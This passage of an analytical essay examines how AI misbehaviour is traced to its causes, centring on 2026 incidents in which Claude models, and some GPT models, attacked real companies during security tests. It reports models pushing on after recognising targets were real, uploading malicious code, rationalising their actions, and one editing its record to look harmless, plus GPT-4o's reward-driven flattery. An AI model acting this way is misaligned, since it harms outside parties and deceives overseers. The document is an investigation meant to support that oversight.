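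Other researchers doubt that the essay changes much. In the same summary, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but not a significant update, and Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. Hilton's number and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because a person could label a network's parts correctly without being able to explain its behaviour, just as someone could label every part in a car engine without being able to explain why the car won't start.

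Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not in the neurons, because she thinks having it everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, an investigator could read neurons one at a time but would still have trouble interpreting the signals that pass between them.

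There is now fairly strong evidence that many neurons are readable, which helps an investigator work out what a suspected neuron does but helps less with finding which neurons to suspect. In the largest Gemma 3 model, 1,000 tokens of a refund run would involve about 286 million neuron activations that matter to the predictions. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A misreading could likewise come from small differences in hundreds of readable neurons, none of which would change the outcome on its own.

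### Tracing behaviour back to training data

Even if the shop found the neurons that produced order B, it wouldn't know why training had left them that way. The developer has to look at the training data, the rewards and the saved versions of the model to find out.

Influence functions estimate how the model would have differed without a particular training example. For a test case t and a training example z, the usual estimate of z's influence on the error is

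influence(z, t) = −gₜᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

Here g_z and gₜ are the parameter changes that would most increase the error on z and t respectively, and H describes how sharply the total training error curves around the finished model. A negative influence means that giving z more weight would reduce the error on t.

To see how the approximation works, suppose a model predicts the average of its ten training values, nine 0s and one 1. It predicts 0.1, and would predict 0 without the 1. The influence method estimates that removing the 1 would lower the prediction by 0.09, close to the true fall of 0.1. The estimate is less reliable for a large network, where training never settles at a single best point and parameters interact in complicated ways.

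In 2023, Anthropic researchers applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that influence was usually spread over many training documents rather than concentrated in a few memorized passages. In larger models, the influential documents were more often related to the question by theme than by shared wording. If the misreading came from influence spread this way, there may be no single document that caused it. Duplicates can also hide a document's influence, because removing one of two copies may change very little (a case of overdetermination).

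Comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, often takes less work. The developer runs the same test on each checkpoint and looks for where the behaviour appears. If a model misreads 0.5 per cent of order numbers at one checkpoint and 3 per cent at the next, the developer can narrow the search to the training between them. But the developer may have changed both the data and the rewards in that interval, and the comparison requires a test that measures the behaviour.

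Investigators can also compare the internals of two versions of a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a specially trained model with the same neuron in the original. Some of the trained models had backdoors, behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger, and the comparison helped an auditor find them. Shone and Dunlap also tested models whose developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge, and most of the removal methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead. A later checkpoint may therefore still be capable of a behaviour it no longer shows.

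The most direct test, and the closest to the but-for test, is to retrain the model without the suspected data. This is expensive, and two training runs on the same data can differ by chance. Developers therefore often retrain smaller models or repeat only the last stage of training. These experiments can miss the cause if the behaviour depends on the model's size or on earlier stages of training.

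### GPT-4o's flattery and the goblins

OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o's flattery shows how hard it is to separate the effects of changes made together. The April 2025 update combined better use of user feedback, changes related to memory, and fresher data. The feedback changes included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its second account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

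Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI's standard tests and its trials with a small number of users had good results, and none of the tests used to approve the release measured flattery. OpenAI released the model and began withdrawing it a few days later.

Three suspected changes give 2³ = 8 combinations, so a full test would mean training eight versions of the model and measuring flattery in each. Removing any one change would fix the problem if it needed all three, but not if any two were enough. OpenAI published no such comparison, so its account is plausible but not established. It could act without one because going back to the previous version removed all the changes at once.

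A more recent investigation reached a clearer conclusion. In April 2026 OpenAI explained why its models had started to mention goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. ChatGPT let users choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for about 2.5 per cent of responses but roughly two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI then examined the reward it had used to train that personality and found that it tended to favour answers that mentioned such creatures. The habit had spread to other personalities, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as training data.

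The goblins were relatively easy to trace because a program can count a word across millions of answers, and the unusual rate in one personality pointed to one reward. Flattery and biased reasoning are harder to measure. In 2026, Anthropic searched its training for the source of biased reasoning and did not find a single root cause.

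## A full investigation: the 2026 incidents with Claude models

Anthropic's search through its training was the last part of an investigation into why Claude models had attacked real companies. The investigation began on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, when Anthropic started checking its own security tests for similar incidents. It found three within a day.

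All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". An outside company, Irregular, had built the networks. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag.

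### The July explanation

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. In the third exercise, an unreleased research model broke into an outside company's application, then identified the company as real and stopped.

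Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test. Anthropic argued that the false prompt had led the models to believe, arguably with good reason, that the real systems were simulations.

The operational part of this explanation has held up. Without an internet connection, none of the attacks could have reached a real company, so the open connection passes the but-for test. The part about belief rested mainly on the models' stated reasoning, and the July post already contained evidence against it. Opus 4.7 recognized in all four runs that the company was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the code to the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

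In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim about belief. It now attributes the attacks to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing. It said it had rushed the earlier claim in order to disclose the incidents quickly.

### The search for other incidents

In the first search, AI agents reviewed about 141,000 test runs but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them. In this incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system in January, three months before the earliest incident in the July post.

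Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding the known incidents again is a useful but limited check, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6 per cent of the time. An AI reviewer can also trust a model's reasoning too much. When Anthropic ran one of its Claude-based monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 per cent when it could not. The large search did find the Mythos 5 incident, so that reasoning didn't completely mislead its reviewer.

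### Testing what Mythos 5 believed

The experiment with fresh copies, described earlier, rules out the explanation that Mythos 5 called the real internet a simulation because it couldn't tell the difference. When the copies saw one tool result at a time, they judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems, compared with about 1 per cent in the original run.

But the copies hadn't seen the prompt, which gave the original model a good reason to expect a simulation. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 100 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each realistic result was twice as likely on the real internet as on a simulated one. After seven independent results, the odds would favour the real internet by 128 (2⁷) to 100. The results weren't independent, though, because one very good simulator could have produced them all. The gap between 79 and 1 per cent therefore overstates the bias,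 but the prompt doesn't excuse Mythos 5's failure to test systematically whether the internet it had reached was real.

Next, Anthropic tested whether the stated belief controlled what the model did. It restarted Mythos 5 just before the model committed to uploading the malicious code and edited the preceding results, for example by adding genuine or fake security certificates. It then let the model take five more turns.

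| Edit | Model says the target may be real | Model acts outside its test environment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | About 45% |
| Signs of a real system | 88% | About 45% |
| Signs of a simulation | Almost never | About 45% |

The realistic edits also had no clear effect on the model's actions when it was restarted from an earlier point, before it had done anything harmful. If the belief had been driving the attack, raising the model's doubts this much should have made it more cautious. However, the edits may have changed what the model wrote more than what it concluded. When Anthropic asked it directly whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the model acknowledged this in 17 per cent of answers with the edits and 10 per cent without them, pooled across both restart points, a difference that could be due to chance.

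A blunter edit did change Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic added a line to a tool result saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never uploaded the code by its original route, although in 22 per cent of re-runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it. This counts against the idea that Mythos 5 would have attacked regardless of what it knew. But tool results from real servers don't usually include such a line, so the model may have taken it as a hint from the testers.

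Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The effect depended on how recent the reminder was.

| Model turns since the reminder | Re-runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model could evidently understand and obey the limit. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model keeps doing something mainly because it has already been doing it, and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents. The edit may also contribute. If the turns after the reminder came from the original run, the edited record shows an agent that has already ignored an instruction, and a model continuing that record may imitate the agent.

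Anthropic also gathered evidence by questioning Mythos 5. When the model admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, it gave a 5 per cent probability that its target was real, then lowered this to 1 or 2 per cent when asked why it was going ahead, although it had received no new evidence about the target. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

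These tests show that Mythos 5 didn't stop when it had reason to doubt the simulation, and that it needed to be nearly certain before it would. They don't show that it secretly knew the truth.

### A lucky stop and a question of permission

In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting when it recognized a real company, but cautioned that more testing was needed. Anthropic later restarted the model from that moment many times and let it take up to ten actions each time.

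| Edit | Re-runs in which the model stood down |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| The company's details look fictional | 0% |
| Neutral opening to the model's reasoning | 14% |
| Opening that says the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Opening that says the target is real | 100% |

So the stop that had made Anthropic optimistic was unusual. The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100. But if whatever kept it going on one turn also kept it going on the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth. The neutral opening, used as a control, shows that inserting any text can change the rate, though by much less than a statement that the target is real.

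The research model had better reason than Mythos 5 to suspect it was in a simulation. After its assigned target shut down automatically at 24 hours, the model used roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real. Some of the evidence suggested a simulation, such as implausibly fast replies. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75 per cent of the time. When Anthropic showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the real targets, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated.

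Another edit gave the model permission to end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. The model then gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was down. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to give up after accidentally making its target unreachable, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working, and the model tried seven more times. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others, but a working command to end the task might have prevented it.

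Opus 4.7's behaviour needs a different explanation, because when asked, the model said 89 per cent of the time that its target was real. But 75 per cent of the time it also said it had authorization. Anthropic edited the transcript to test the two beliefs separately.

| Edit | Only reads data from the real system | Changes data, bypasses a login or scans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 50% | 17% |
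| Banner forbidding access | 21% | 2% |
| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with only 48 re-runs per edit, but the effect of forbidding access is too large to be chance. A clear statement of scope in the prompt probably would have stopped this attack, but more evidence that the company was real would not have. The July explanation combined this incident with the other two, which made the mistaken belief that this was a simulation look like a cause of all three.

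### Weak evidence from activations

Anthropic then checked Mythos 5's activations for signs of unexpressed doubt. The template lens found activations associated with words like "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2 per cent of positions in comparable text. Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English, described something as real during 44 of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly referred to a simulation. Anthropic reports no comparison rate for the second figure. Because the systems were real, a description of a payment page might mention that it was real even if the model hadn't noticed.

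The descriptions also suggested rationalization in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. Some described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this could simply describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated.

For the research model, Anthropic found similar signals in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it wouldn't attack a real target and then continued. It found none in answers where the model chose to stop. If those were the other 15 answers to the same question, their lack of signals means little, because a signal that appears in about 5 per cent of answers would be absent from all 15 about half the time by chance. Anthropic calls all this evidence weak, and the conclusions wouldn't change much if the evidence turned out to be wrong.

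### The search through training

To find out where the biased reasoning came from, Anthropic wrote 12 simulated scenarios that tempt a model to reason its way around a rule. It ran each one five times per model, and an AI grader scored the bias from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 had a median score of 4, compared with 1 for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But several older models, including Opus 4.5 and 4.6, scored worse than Mythos 5, so a general tendency towards biased reasoning can't explain why Mythos 5 was the most willing to attack.

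Anthropic then looked for the behaviour in training. Milder forms, such as arguing that a shortcut was within the letter of the rules, appeared in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0 per cent later. If the rewards had directly encouraged this behaviour, it should have become more common.

A much rarer form resembles the incident more closely. In about 0.025 per cent of all its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was simulated, which was true in those episodes. Many training environments are simulations, so a model could learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. This is a plausible origin of the behaviour, but Anthropic hasn't shown that removing those episodes would have prevented the attack.

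The strongest lead is that Anthropic released Mythos 5 without training it on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It had trained one version with these exercises and one without, and chose the one without because employees found it more usable and the exercises seemed to make the model lazy. To test the effect later, Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint in the middle of training and used a broader set of exercises.

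| Version | Median bias score |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint from the middle of training | 6 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4 |
| Same checkpoint, continued with more exercises | 2 |

Anthropic now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably made Mythos 5 less aligned than later models. This comparison is the closest the investigation came to retraining a model without a suspected cause. But the broader set of exercises included more than those Anthropic had originally dropped, and at the time the two versions had misbehaved in similar ways and at only slightly different rates. The missing exercises are better described as a safeguard that might have helped than as the origin of the behaviour.

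### UK AISI's separate incident

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that internet access was accidental in Anthropic's tests but deliberate in AISI's. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a testing system and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI's August report covered 122 runs by seven models. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of those runs, nine of which were by Mythos 5 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

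The ten runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible within its scope. AISI says this can't fully explain the behaviour, because the agent did similar things in some runs where it had all the necessary instructions. AISI also looked for earlier cases and, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts by the time of the article.

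AISI was more careful in its August report than Anthropic had been in July, and left open what the agent had believed. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduced the October follow-up by Järviniemi and colleagues. In their experiment described earlier, Mythos 5 kept attacking in all 25 samples, even with 16 pieces of information suggesting that its target was a real outsider. With so few samples, the true rate at which it stands down could still be as high as about 11 per cent.

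In the original run, the software had replaced older parts of the trace with a summary that called real people "personas", so the model's unsupported conclusion became part of the record it was working from. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced this wording in all their experiments. Their results therefore show that the attack could continue without it, but not how much it contributed to the original attack.

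One line of text stopped the upload in Anthropic's test, but 16 pieces of information failed to stop the attack in AISI's. Where the text appeared may explain part of this difference. Anthropic's line came immediately before the model's decision, whereas AISI's information was inside a long summary that also listed the next steps of the attack. The wording and the tasks differed too, so a proper comparison would have to test the same sentence in both positions within the same task.

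Both organizations also tested a range of models in new simulated scenarios. Anthropic counted runs with any severely harmful action, and AISI counted runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Anthropic's scenarios | AISI's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

The absolute rates clearly depend on the test, but Mythos 5 did far worse than the other three models on both tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of AISI's runs, so the problem isn't confined to one company. That figure is hard to interpret, because GPT-6 Astra's output correctly described the tool results as fabricated in 89 per cent of its runs.

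XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about why newer Claude models did better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may realize more often that they are being tested. Anthropic's experiment with the extra exercises supports the first explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues found much more suspicion of alignment tests among the newer models, which supports the second. Both explanations could be true, and neither set of experiments distinguishes between them.

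Anthropic's October assessment of the AISI incident was harsher than its September report on four incidents of its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Anthropic called the model's behaviour in the AISI incident "a severe form of dishonesty". The agent had edited its earlier activity to look harmless after somebody challenged it in public. In September, Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment, but that finding covers only its own four incidents and shouldn't be applied to Mythos 5 in general.

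### How well the conclusions hold up

The best-supported conclusion is that the July explanation was inadequate. Opus 4.7's transcripts contradict it, and the replays of the research model and Mythos 5 give further reasons to reject it. There is also good evidence that a clear prohibition placed just before the decision stops most of these attacks. Most of these experiments compared edited and unedited versions of the same transcript, which makes them less sensitive to grading errors.

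The comparison between 79 and 1 per cent doesn't have this protection, because Anthropic obtained the two figures in different ways. The difference is so large that some bias seems likely, but the size of the bias is uncertain. The claim that Mythos 5 knew the truth and hid it has much weaker support, because it depends on inconsistent answers and on activations that are hard to interpret. Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

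AISI's results are only a partly independent check. AISI has no obvious reason to protect Anthropic, but it simulated the environments with a version of Petri, an Anthropic testing tool. Anthropic's Opus 5 ran those simulations and classified the outputs, and it was also one of the models tested. If Claude models all fail to recognise certain attacks or bad arguments, both investigations could have missed them.

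Anthropic also has an interest in its models looking good. That makes its most damaging findings more credible, since it had little to gain from retracting its first account or admitting a mistake in training. Its reassuring claims, especially that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and that newer models are safer, need more outside evidence. So does its description of Mythos 5 as an outlier. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 did worse than every other production model in all its simulated scenarios, but its own chart of attempts to escape a test environment shows a higher rate for the older Sonnet 4.6 (70 per cent) than for Mythos 5 (59 per cent).

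Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation of the model's reasoning. Repeating the replays requires access to the model, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. Its agreement with METR covers all four incidents and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement also lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with METR, and its initial eight-week term can be extended by the two organisations. AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review. With this access, METR could repeat the main replays using another company's graders and ask Anthropic's staff about the training decisions. This would test the conclusions that depend most on Anthropic's judgement.
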